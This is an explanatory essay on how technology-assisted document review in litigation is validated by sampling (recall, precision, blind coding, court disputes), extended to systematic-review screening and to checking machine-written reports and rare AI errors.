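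A validation sample drawn after the cull does not reveal the loss. The hit reports that parties exchange when they negotiate search terms, which count how often each term appears, don't reveal it either. Grossman and Cormack consider these reports nearly useless for judging how good the terms are. The remedy is to sample the collection as it stood before the cull, or to test the excluded documents separately, as Hedin's model protocol does.

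### Coders who know what they are expected to find

Grossman and Cormack compare much of the validation in litigation to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A panel of 13 experts tested Hans in blinders, with questioners who knew the answers to some questions but not others. Hans was right only when the questioner knew the answer, because people were giving him cues, perhaps unintentionally. A person coding a sample from the discard pile has a much plainer cue, because the review has already rejected every document in that pile. Grossman and Cormack argue that once coders know or can guess the earlier decisions, no one can put a limit on the error in the recall estimate.

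The barristers' review in Ireland is an example of the bias. The administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had more than 300 million documents to search. They planned to use Cormack and Grossman's CAL tool. To show the court that it was no worse than a leading commercial tool, they had ten experienced barristers try both on 169,000 of the documents. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes how the barristers behaved.

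They write that people coding a discard-pile sample have an incentive to mark as few documents relevant as possible, because that raises the recall figure. Consciously or not, these coders apply a stricter standard than the reviewers did during the review. One group of requests, covering assessments of the insurance market and of the company's business model, was worded so vaguely that coders could justify rejecting practically everything in the sample. Measured recall was 98 percent when the original reviewers coded the sample and 100 percent when a different pair did. The second pair had not worked on that review, but they presumably knew they were coding a discard-pile sample.

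*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, in which the same decisions often train the software, determine when the review stops and then measure how well it did. If a reviewer wrongly treats draft contracts as irrelevant, the software learns to rank drafts low, so reviewers stop finding responsive documents and the review ends. If the same reviewer then codes the validation sample, they will reject the drafts in it too and report excellent recall.

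Cormack and colleagues offer two strategies that build blind coding into the TAR process, and illustrate both with the insurer litigation. Reviewers who can't tell which documents count toward a test have no reason to judge those documents more strictly than the rest. Both strategies compare TAR's recall with the recall people would have achieved by reading every document. This is a fairer standard for a court than a supposedly perfect answer key, because exhaustive manual review is the traditional alternative and its results are far from perfect.

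Other papers from the same litigation suggest how much blinding matters. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* reports that the commercial tool's average recall was 52 percent in the blind samples, compared with 70 percent in the original reviewers' elusion tests. Harbison and colleagues report 57 percent for the blind samples, and both papers report an average of about 76 percent for the CAL tool.

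The two papers share authors and describe the same testing program, but their figures for the commercial tool differ most on the requests about claims handling. One paper reports a blind recall estimate of 69 percent and the other reports 88 percent. The original reviewers' test gave 89 percent, so it overstated recall by 20 points if the first figure is right and by one point if the second is. The blind estimates are lower on average than the original reviewers' estimates in both papers, but the size of the bias is uncertain.

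Blind coding also doesn't change the coder's own idea of relevance, and the barristers' ideas drifted. Four of them reviewed documents about the auditors' work at roughly the same pace. In the 33rd batch, one marked 4 percent relevant, while the others marked 41, 62 and 99 percent. The strictest reviewer ran out of relevant documents two batches later, and the most generous kept finding them until the 52nd. If the strictest reviewer had then coded a validation sample, blind or not, most of the documents the most generous reviewer was still finding would not have counted as missed.

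Harbison and colleagues write that reviewers who drifted had often learned to associate certain words with relevance, usually incorrectly, even though the right criterion was in their briefing notes. The project gave each reviewer 10 percent of a partner's documents to review, which exposed drift quickly but did not stop it. Quality control also could not determine which reviewer was right. On the requests about the auditors' work, two paired reviewers gave the same answer 74 percent of the time. Lawyers who knew the case well agreed with one of them 72 percent of the time and with the other 69 percent.

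Some of these disagreements were fundamental. On three groups of requests, the project let reviewers grade relevance in four steps, from "strongly agree" to "not relevant." For one group, paired reviewers were at least two steps apart on a fifth of the documents. A second reviewer, coding blind, would reveal such a split, which is useful to know before a party reports a single recall figure. But a judge or the parties would still have to decide what the request means.

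### High recall and an unusable production

A review can find nearly all the responsive documents and still leave the other side with a production it can't use. United Airlines used TAR to select its main production in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (D.D.C. 2018). It gave the plaintiffs figures from a control set, but the production itself looked very different. Only about 600,000 of its 3.5 million documents were responsive, according to CloudNine's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant’s TAR Review Glitch*.

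The validation sample showed 97 percent recall and 17 percent precision. Logikcull's *AI-Driven Discovery Process Produces Millions of Unresponsive Docs* recounts that United took weeks to explain why these results differed so much from the control set. United eventually disclosed that it had misreported the control-set figures, and said that higher recall had lowered precision. The plaintiffs replied that they did not understand the explanation.

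The explanation is broadly plausible, because producing more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision. But it does not excuse the misreported figures, on which the plaintiffs had based their expectations. At 97 percent recall, United had missed only about 19,000 responsive documents, and it had also produced 2.9 million irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs would have to read or rank the whole production to find what they had asked for. If their review recognized 80 percent of the responsive documents in it, they would end up with about 78 percent of the total, and they would have paid for work that United's review had not done.

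United argued that its precision was reasonable. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly did not decide whether it was, because the plaintiffs' motion depended on whether they could have anticipated so many irrelevant documents. The defendants objected to an extension, but she gave the plaintiffs six more months for discovery. This gave them more time to read the documents but did not fix the production. The plaintiffs argued that fixing it would have required retraining the software from scratch.

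In this case the validation sample worked, since it revealed a result that the control set had not predicted. The parties' protocol had identified precision as a concern, but that did not prevent the dispute. A requesting party can protect itself by asking for recall, precision and the counts behind them at each stage, and by agreeing on minimums for both measures. Precision matters more in LLM review if nobody reads the documents the software flags, because the irrelevant ones then go straight to the requesting party.

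### When the missing documents are the important ones

Recall gives a routine invoice the same weight as an executive's admission that a product was dangerous. Keeling makes this point in his account of the Redgrave study, writing that a single document can reshape a timeline or expose a risk the legal team had not appreciated. He also writes that the LLM left behind fewer important documents than the human team did, but his evidence does not measure importance. He cites the LLM's higher recall and the share of responsive documents among those set aside, which was about 1 percent for the LLM and 3 percent for the team.

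A collection might have 10,000 responsive documents, 20 of which could decide the case. If a review with 80 percent recall is as likely to find each of those 20 as any of the others, it will miss four of them on average and have about a 1 percent chance of finding them all.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* says that CAL tends to bring up the most relevant and important documents first, which is plausible for a memo that discusses the disputed subject at length. But a guarded two-line email between people who know they are in trouble may be much harder to find, as the euphemisms in Blair and Maron's collection were.

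Judge Gilbert's order and Hedin's model protocol address this with a check on whether the missed documents in the sample are important and add anything new. This check is much better at finding a missing category of documents than a single missing document. If the review in the example discarded 970,000 documents, a sample of 2,400 would contain about five of the 2,000 responsive documents it missed. The chance of finding any of the four decisive ones would be only about 1 percent. But if 500 of the missed documents were important, perhaps because the software had ranked one department's test reports low, the chance of finding at least one would be about 70 percent.

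In the *Diisocyanates* litigation, after the defendants said they had finished their TAR reviews, the special master ordered some of them in October 2022 to review more documents. The Sedona Conference reports that he relied on a qualitative as well as a quantitative evaluation in finding their decision to stop unreasonable.

The requesting party's best hope of finding a single decisive document is a reference to it somewhere else. Forrest, in his ACEDS article, expects AI to make that search affordable for small legal teams. Software could search a production for messages containing "see attached" or "per my earlier memo" and list those whose attachment or memo is missing. It could also compare the production with regulatory filings and third-party documents, flag custodians with unexplained gaps in their email, and identify participants in relevant exchanges whose files nobody searched.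 Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers and is describing what such tools might do, not a tested method. But because this kind of search follows surviving traces instead of relying on a random sample, it could find a document that validation would almost certainly miss.

### The producing party grades its own review

The producing party usually chooses the software, trains it, decides when to stop the review, selects the person who codes the validation sample, and reports the result. It gains from a good result at each step.

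*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. It argues that courts' interest in high recall and precision has encouraged parties to game both. Cameron puts the objection more simply: "You can't mark your own homework." The producing party does have something to lose, since its lawyer signs the certification and an embarrassing document may surface elsewhere, but these risks deter it only if someone is likely to discover the failure.

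Courts have differed on what an opponent may see when it distrusts the coding. In a second *Biomet* ruling, in August 2013, the judge refused to order Biomet to disclose the whole seed set, including the irrelevant documents. He wrote that he was "puzzled" about the plaintiffs' authority for the request, because the federal rules cover only relevant documents, but he encouraged Biomet to reconsider in a spirit of cooperation.

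*Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) came out differently because the plaintiffs had some evidence of errors. They argued that the city's reviewers had marked too many documents non-responsive during training, which taught the software to reject responsive ones. The city gave the court a private description of its process and its reviewers' training. The court also examined 20 documents and found that reviewers had initially coded five incorrectly. It concluded that these errors were not enough to cast doubt on the software, particularly because the training set contained more than 7,000 documents.

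That comparison is weak because nobody had checked the coding of all 7,000. If the 20 had been a random sample, five errors would suggest that reviewers had miscoded about a quarter of the training set, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 600 to 3,400 documents. If someone had picked the 20 because they looked wrong, they would reveal very little about the rest. In either case, the size of the training set does not help in estimating its error rate.

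The court's remedy was sounder than its arithmetic. It ordered the city to give the plaintiffs random samples of non-privileged documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive. Its reasons were the volume of documents, the low rate of responsive documents among those the software had selected for review, and the plaintiffs' examples of possible mistakes. Unlike 20 documents of uncertain origin, a random sample can show whether mistakes are isolated or systematic.

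The court warned judges against acting as "super-managers" of a party's internal review without good cause, and it neither took over the city's review nor found the process defective. It treated the city's description of its process as protected work product, so the plaintiffs could check the reviewers' decisions but not learn how the city had trained them. This is a sensible compromise, though it helps only a party that can first produce some examples of error.

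Another remedy is to let the opponent take part from the start. In *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), after months of argument over search terms, the court ordered the city to use TAR on more than two million documents. At the city's request, the plaintiff helped make the relevance decisions that trained the software, so that the plaintiff would have less to dispute later. This reduced the city's influence over the ranking. But the city had to produce only the 10,000 top-ranked documents, however many others were responsive, and it had to carry out quality assurance only if the plaintiff insisted and paid half the cost, so neither side was obliged to measure what the ranking missed.

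Asking a judge to decide whether a method works can be very expensive. In *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America*, the judge held two full days of evidentiary hearings and 11 further conferences before essentially telling the parties to work it out themselves. Grossman and Cormack suggest that courts instead borrow the questions they ask about scientific testimony, known as the *Daubert* factors, without holding a full hearing in every dispute. Courts would ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether the test has passed peer review, what the method's error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it.

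This would make it harder for a party to defend a poor method by pointing out that everyone uses it. It would also favor methods with published research behind them, including Grossman and Cormack's own. They acknowledge that using a tested tool does not show that a party used it properly. The party would still need a neutral person, or someone from the other side, to check a sample of its decisions.

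### How often validated reviews fail

Nobody knows how often a production that passed validation was seriously incomplete. The Sedona Conference's collection of TAR decisions through 2022 leaves out cases in which parties used TAR without challenge, so it cannot show how many reviews succeeded or how many failed without anyone noticing.

The collection does include failures that came to light. In the *Santa Fe* tobacco litigation, the plaintiffs wanted to know why predictive coding had missed hundreds of thousands of potentially responsive documents. The court agreed in 2018 that a problem with the predictive coding had kept the defendants from producing everything they should have, and allowed the plaintiffs a three-hour deposition about the search. In a later dispute related to *Broiler Chicken*, a company outside the lawsuit produced few emails, but the defendants' productions contained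 many more involving that company. The court ordered the company to explain how it had culled its files and to justify what it had left out. Neither example shows how often a review passes a proper validation test and then proves deficient.

The best direct evidence comes from projects that tested the same review in more than one way. The Redgrave comparison found a wide gap between the results of the older tool's elusion test and those of the blind sample. Cormack and Grossman add that disagreement with the expert does not make the human review unreasonable, so even this gap does not prove that a court would have found the production deficient. The Irish lawsuit settled before the project finished, so there are blind results for only six of the ten groups of requests. These are two matters out of an unknown number, and neither was chosen at random.

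To estimate the failure rate reliably, researchers would have to recode random samples of documents from many closed cases, including those in which nobody complained. The files belong to the producing parties, who have little reason to reopen a review that their opponents accepted.

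## What the procedure offers for checking other machine work

Nobody knows how often validated reviews fail, yet several groups have held up document review as an example of how to decide when to trust AI. The fullest account is the law chapter of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a long report on the ethics of autonomous systems. It sets four conditions for what it calls informed trust in AI that courts and lawyers use:

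- **Effectiveness:** sound empirical evidence shows that the system is fit for its purpose.
- **Competence:** the system's creators specify the skills needed to run it, and its operators have them.
- **Accountability:** everyone involved, from the designer to the person who validates the results, has a clear responsibility for the outcome and must answer questions about it.
- **Transparency:** people with a stake in the results can get pertinent information about how the system works and how well it has done.

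Document review meets some of these conditions better than others. A blind sample provides evidence of effectiveness, and Rule 26(g) makes a named lawyer accountable. Transparency depends on the protocol and the judge, as the different outcomes in *Cerebras* and *Schulte* show. Of the four conditions, document review meets competence least well. IEEE found that the operators of legal AI were "essentially deemed to be capable of determining their own competence." It warned that someone who knows too little statistics might overestimate a search's accuracy and stop looking too soon.

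The chapter also distinguishes benchmarks from validation. A benchmark compares several systems on the same task to show whether a system can work, while validation samples what one system did in a particular case to show whether it worked there. IEEE calls the TREC Legal Track "a shining example" of benchmarking and a possible basis for standards and certification programs. In a 2019 keynote, *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*, Economou, the chair of IEEE's law committee, described certificates that lawyers, judges and the public could all understand. He was also chief executive of H5, which produced one of the results the chapter praises.

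Hedin wrote his model protocol after discussing with Economou how lawyers could act on the four conditions. He attributes most disputes over TAR to a lack of trust, and wants a producing party to disclose only as much about its process as is needed to establish trust. He adds that LLM tools still need both benchmarks and tests of their results in each case.

Grossman and Cormack wanted a recognized body to certify review tools and validation protocols, but as of January 2021 they knew of none that did. ISO/IEC 27050, an international standard for electronic discovery, did not cover how to measure a tool's effectiveness. Certifying a tool would not guarantee good results on every request, since the same TREC team could do well on one and badly on another. A certified validation protocol would be more useful because it would apply to the finished work.

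### What makes a review testable

People need the four conditions to hold before they can trust a system, but some kinds of work meet them much more easily than others. Document review has several features that make it possible to check by sampling. The table compares it with two other tasks that people now give to software.

| Feature | Document review | Screening studies for a systematic review | Writing a research report |
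|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | Documents | Abstracts of studies | Claims, many of which depend on others |
| A yes-or-no question | Is it responsive? | Does it meet the inclusion criteria? | Several questions, including whether a claim is true and whether it matters |
| A countable whole to sample from | The files collected | The records that a database search returned | The claims made, but not what the report left out |
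| An expert who can judge each item | A lawyer who knows the case | A researcher in the field | An expert, who may have to repeat some of the research |
| An opponent with a motive to object | The requesting party | Usually none | Usually none |
| A judge with sanctions | Yes | No, though a journal can refuse to publish | Usually none |
| A remedy | Review more documents | Screen more abstracts | Rewrite the report and check it again |

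Recall can be estimated in document review because the collection is made up of separate items that can be counted, and an expert can answer a yes-or-no question about each one. The opponent and the judge give the producing party a reason to estimate recall honestly, and the party can fix a bad result by reviewing more documents. Even document review has these features only in part. Lawyers disagree about what is responsive, and an opponent who never sees the validation figures has little basis for objecting.

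### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, such as how accurate a blood test is, and combines the results. A database search returns thousands of abstracts, and researchers decide which studies to keep. Software can rank the abstracts and learn from each decision, as it does in continuous active learning. Systematic review and legal document review share many methods and some test data.

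Medical researchers usually set a higher recall target than lawyers do. According to *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, they commonly accept only 95 or 100 percent, though some have considered values as low as 55 percent.

When the target is that high, it is unreliable to estimate the number of relevant documents at the start and stop at a percentage of it, as the *Diisocyanates* defendants proposed. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) give an example with 20,000 abstracts, 500 of them relevant, and an initial random sample of 1,000. Reviewers who stop at 95 percent of the estimated total will fall short of 95 percent recall 48 percent of the time. Another 29 percent of the time, the estimate is so high that they will read every abstract.

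Callaghan and Müller-Hansen instead propose that reviewers abandon the ranking partway through and draw the remaining abstracts at random. After each draw, the reviewers calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant abstracts if recall were still below the target. They stop when that probability falls below 5 percent.

Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant studies and 10,000 abstracts remain unread. If recall is below 95 percent, at least 11 of those abstracts must be relevant. To rule that out, the reviewers would have to read nearly 2,400 random abstracts without finding any relevant ones. With a 75 percent target, about 460 would be enough. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's simulations based on completed reviews, the random-sampling test rarely missed its 95 percent target, but it saved an average of only 17 percent of the reading.

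Later tests have found few rules as reliable. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections averaging 3,600 records, about 5 percent of them relevant. Only the method based on Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test reliably met its recall target, and it tended to stop late. QuantCI usually met the target too, but in about half of the simulations it never triggered a stop. Most of the other methods stopped too early when the review reached a plateau, a stretch with no new relevant studies before the software found another group of them. Müller-Hansen co-wrote the study, so he helped assess his own method, but the team has published its code for others to check.

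In May 2026, *When to stop reviewing* reported similar trouble with three simpler rules in ASReview, a screening program. No setting of any rule worked on all five collections tested. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* warns that the manual decisions used as answer keys in such simulations probably contain errors, partly because screeners get tired.

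Researchers have therefore carried the statistics over successfully, though this requires more reading, but they have been much less consistent about using them. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, published in August 2025, examined reviews from three organizations that set standards for such work (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and Environmental Evidence). In 96 of the reviews, software had excluded records that no person read. Of those 96, 57 did not say what rule had determined when to stop, and only seven discussed the bias or other limitations this might introduce. Software makers are partly responsible, since only one of the five major screening tools that Repke and colleagues name has a statistical stopping criterion, and some popular platforms don't give users the figures they would need to calculate one elsewhere.

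The lack of an opponent probably explains part of this. A requesting party that suspects it is missing evidence can ask a judge for a sample, while the patients and doctors who rely on a medical review usually don't know that anything is missing. But every Environmental Evidence review that automatically excluded records named its stopping rule, compared with about 30 percent of the Cochrane reviews. Editors could do some of an opponent's work by requiring such details. Critics of a published review, unlike a requesting party, can find most of the abstracts in databases that outsiders can search, so they could sample the rejected records if the reviewers published their search and their decisions.

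Good recall may still not be enough to get the right answer, because recall counts every study equally and one large study can outweigh several small ones. In the study of medical tests described earlier, Fletcher and Stevenson also checked what would happen if reviewers stopped once they had found at least 70 percent of the relevant studies. The verdict on whether a test detects more than 75 percent of people with a condition differed from the full-evidence verdict for 15 of 135 questions. The verdict on whether it gives false alarms for fewer than 10 percent of people without the condition differed for only five.

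### Machine-written research reports

Suppose software also reads the studies and writes the report, which makes 300 factual claims, each with a citation. An expert can check a random sample of the claims against their sources and estimate what share of all 300 are accurate. This estimate is useful and resembles precision in document review.

Checking a report's claims does not reveal what the report left out, just as checking a production does not reveal what the search missed. An expert could confirm all 300 claims without learning that the software had overlooked the largest study on the subject. Readers are also poor at noticing such gaps. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51 to 60 percent of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7 percent.

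A good log would let an expert count some omissions. If the software recorded every study its search returned, the expert could sample the ones it didn't use and ask whether any belonged in the report, which is the same task as checking a screening. But an expert couldn't sample the objections, alternative explanations and qualifications that a better author would have included, because no list of them exists.

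Average accuracy is also misleading when claims depend on one another. In a small test reported in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), an LLM-assisted system judged 16 articles against four criteria, such as whether they covered the right population. Experts had decided that all 16 met all four. The system got 53 of the 64 judgments right, or 83 percent, but only eight of the 16 articles passed every criterion. With so few articles, the 95 percent confidence interval for that pass rate runs from 28 to 72 percent. The sample contained no articles that should have been rejected, so the test could not show how often the system would wrongly accept one.

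A research report can involve longer chains of reasoning. If its conclusion depends on ten claims, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent.

One error may be enough to make the conclusion wrong. Suppose that 299 of the 300 claims are accurate and the other confuses milligrams with micrograms. An expert who checks a random 60 has a one-in-five chance of finding it. An expert who finds no errors can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the claims are accurate, but the recommended dose could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. It would be better to identify the claims the conclusion depends on and check every one, but the expert would then have to read the report closely and follow its argument, which sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

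Correcting a report is also harder than extending a document review. Lawyers who find too many missed documents can read further and keep the decisions they have already made. But if software rewrites a report to fix one error, it may change claims the expert has already checked, so those checks no longer count. The person responsible can reduce this risk by allowing only marked changes and checking each one.

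### Rare and serious errors

Document review can be acceptable even when it misses many relevant documents, because finding the rest would often cost more than it is worth. It makes no sense to accept as many errors from a machine that could do great harm with a single mistake, such as one that gives medical advice or writes the code for a power station.

Suppose one in every 10,000 of a system's outputs is dangerous. A random sample of 3,000 outputs then has a 74 percent chance (0.9999 to the 3,000th power) of containing no dangerous ones.

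| Share of outputs that are bad | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 |

If a sample of 3,000 outputs contains no bad ones, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about one output in 1,000 is bad. A system that has produced a million outputs could still have produced about 1,000 bad ones.

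These figures hold only if the checker recognizes every dangerous output. A checker who recognizes only seven in ten would have about a 19 percent chance of finding one in the sample of 3,000. A checker who wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless outputs would raise about 30 false alarms in a sample that contains, on average, 0.3 dangerous outputs. Someone would have to re-examine each alarm, knowing that it was almost certainly false.

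Checkers can improve their chances of finding errors by looking where mistakes are most likely. For example, they could read every output that mentions a drug dose, or have other software rank the outputs by how suspicious they look and start at the top, much as continuous active learning does with documents. They would still have to sample the rest at random to check whether the ranking had missed a whole category of errors, and that sample would have the same limits as the one in the table.

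A producing party can validate a review before it declares the production complete, and hand over any documents it missed. But when a machine has already sent a wrong payment or given a patient bad advice, sampling its past work can only show how often such errors happen, not undo them. A clean sample is also weak evidence that a machine is safe from rare, serious and irreversible errors, so the people in charge need to restrict what it can do or have someone approve the riskiest actions beforehand.

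### A model for oversight or a warning

Some writers see document review as a model for checking other machine work, with good reason. A 2021 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* presents it as a case of AI adoption "fostered by effectiveness testing." *Technology-Assisted Review for High Recall Retrieval*, a 2025 tutorial for the ICAIL conference on AI and law, describes discovery and similar searches as the largest and best-established use of AI in law, with lessons for other uses. Researchers and lawyers also broadly agreed on recall and precision as measures, both of which a judge can understand.

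In 2019 IEEE found no such agreement on how to measure software that helps judges decide criminal sentences. It cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a defendant's risk score, although neither the court nor the defendant knew how the software had calculated it. A party to a civil lawsuit can sometimes get more evidence about a search through old emails than Loomis had about his score. Sampling has also exposed failures in discovery, such as the 2.9 million irrelevant documents in United's production.

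The same history also supports the less flattering view that courts and lawyers accepted the technology before anyone had measured most of it. According to IEEE, Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study found that two automated systems "conclusively" outperformed human reviewers, and Judge Peck drew on it when he approved TAR. But the study covered only the two best TREC teams, and their lead in recall was not statistically significant. Courts nonetheless came to approve a whole category of software.

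Grossman and Cormack recall that many vendors took advantage of this by relabeling their existing search products as TAR and citing the TREC results and the 2011 study as proof that the products worked. Most of the TAR methods at TREC, however, had done worse than manual review. In mid-2020, Grossman and Cormack knew of no independent evaluation of the commercial products sold as TAR 2.0. They had their own method to defend, but later tests in the Irish litigation support their account to some extent, since the commercial tool there found fewer of the relevant documents than theirs did.

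The legal profession has not made testing a general duty either. A working group drafted guidelines urging lawyers and courts to investigate whether an AI tool is fit for its purpose. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, people outside the group decided not to submit the draft to the House of Delegates, the American Bar Association's policymaking body, and asked instead for a white paper, which had not appeared by late 2021.

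Both accounts are accurate. Researchers developed sound ways to measure a review, and some courts and litigants used them well. But courts approved the technology without requiring those measurements in every case, and in *Schulte* the plaintiffs could not get them even though an LLM was making the final decisions. When validation was thorough, it was usually because an opponent had bargained for it or a judge had ordered it. A company that checks its own AI by sampling, and lets nobody outside see the results, would have the statistics without the pressure that made litigants use them properly. It could supply some of that pressure by giving an independent checker access to the rejected or unread work, the right to publish the sample results, and the power to require more checking before anyone relies on the AI's work.
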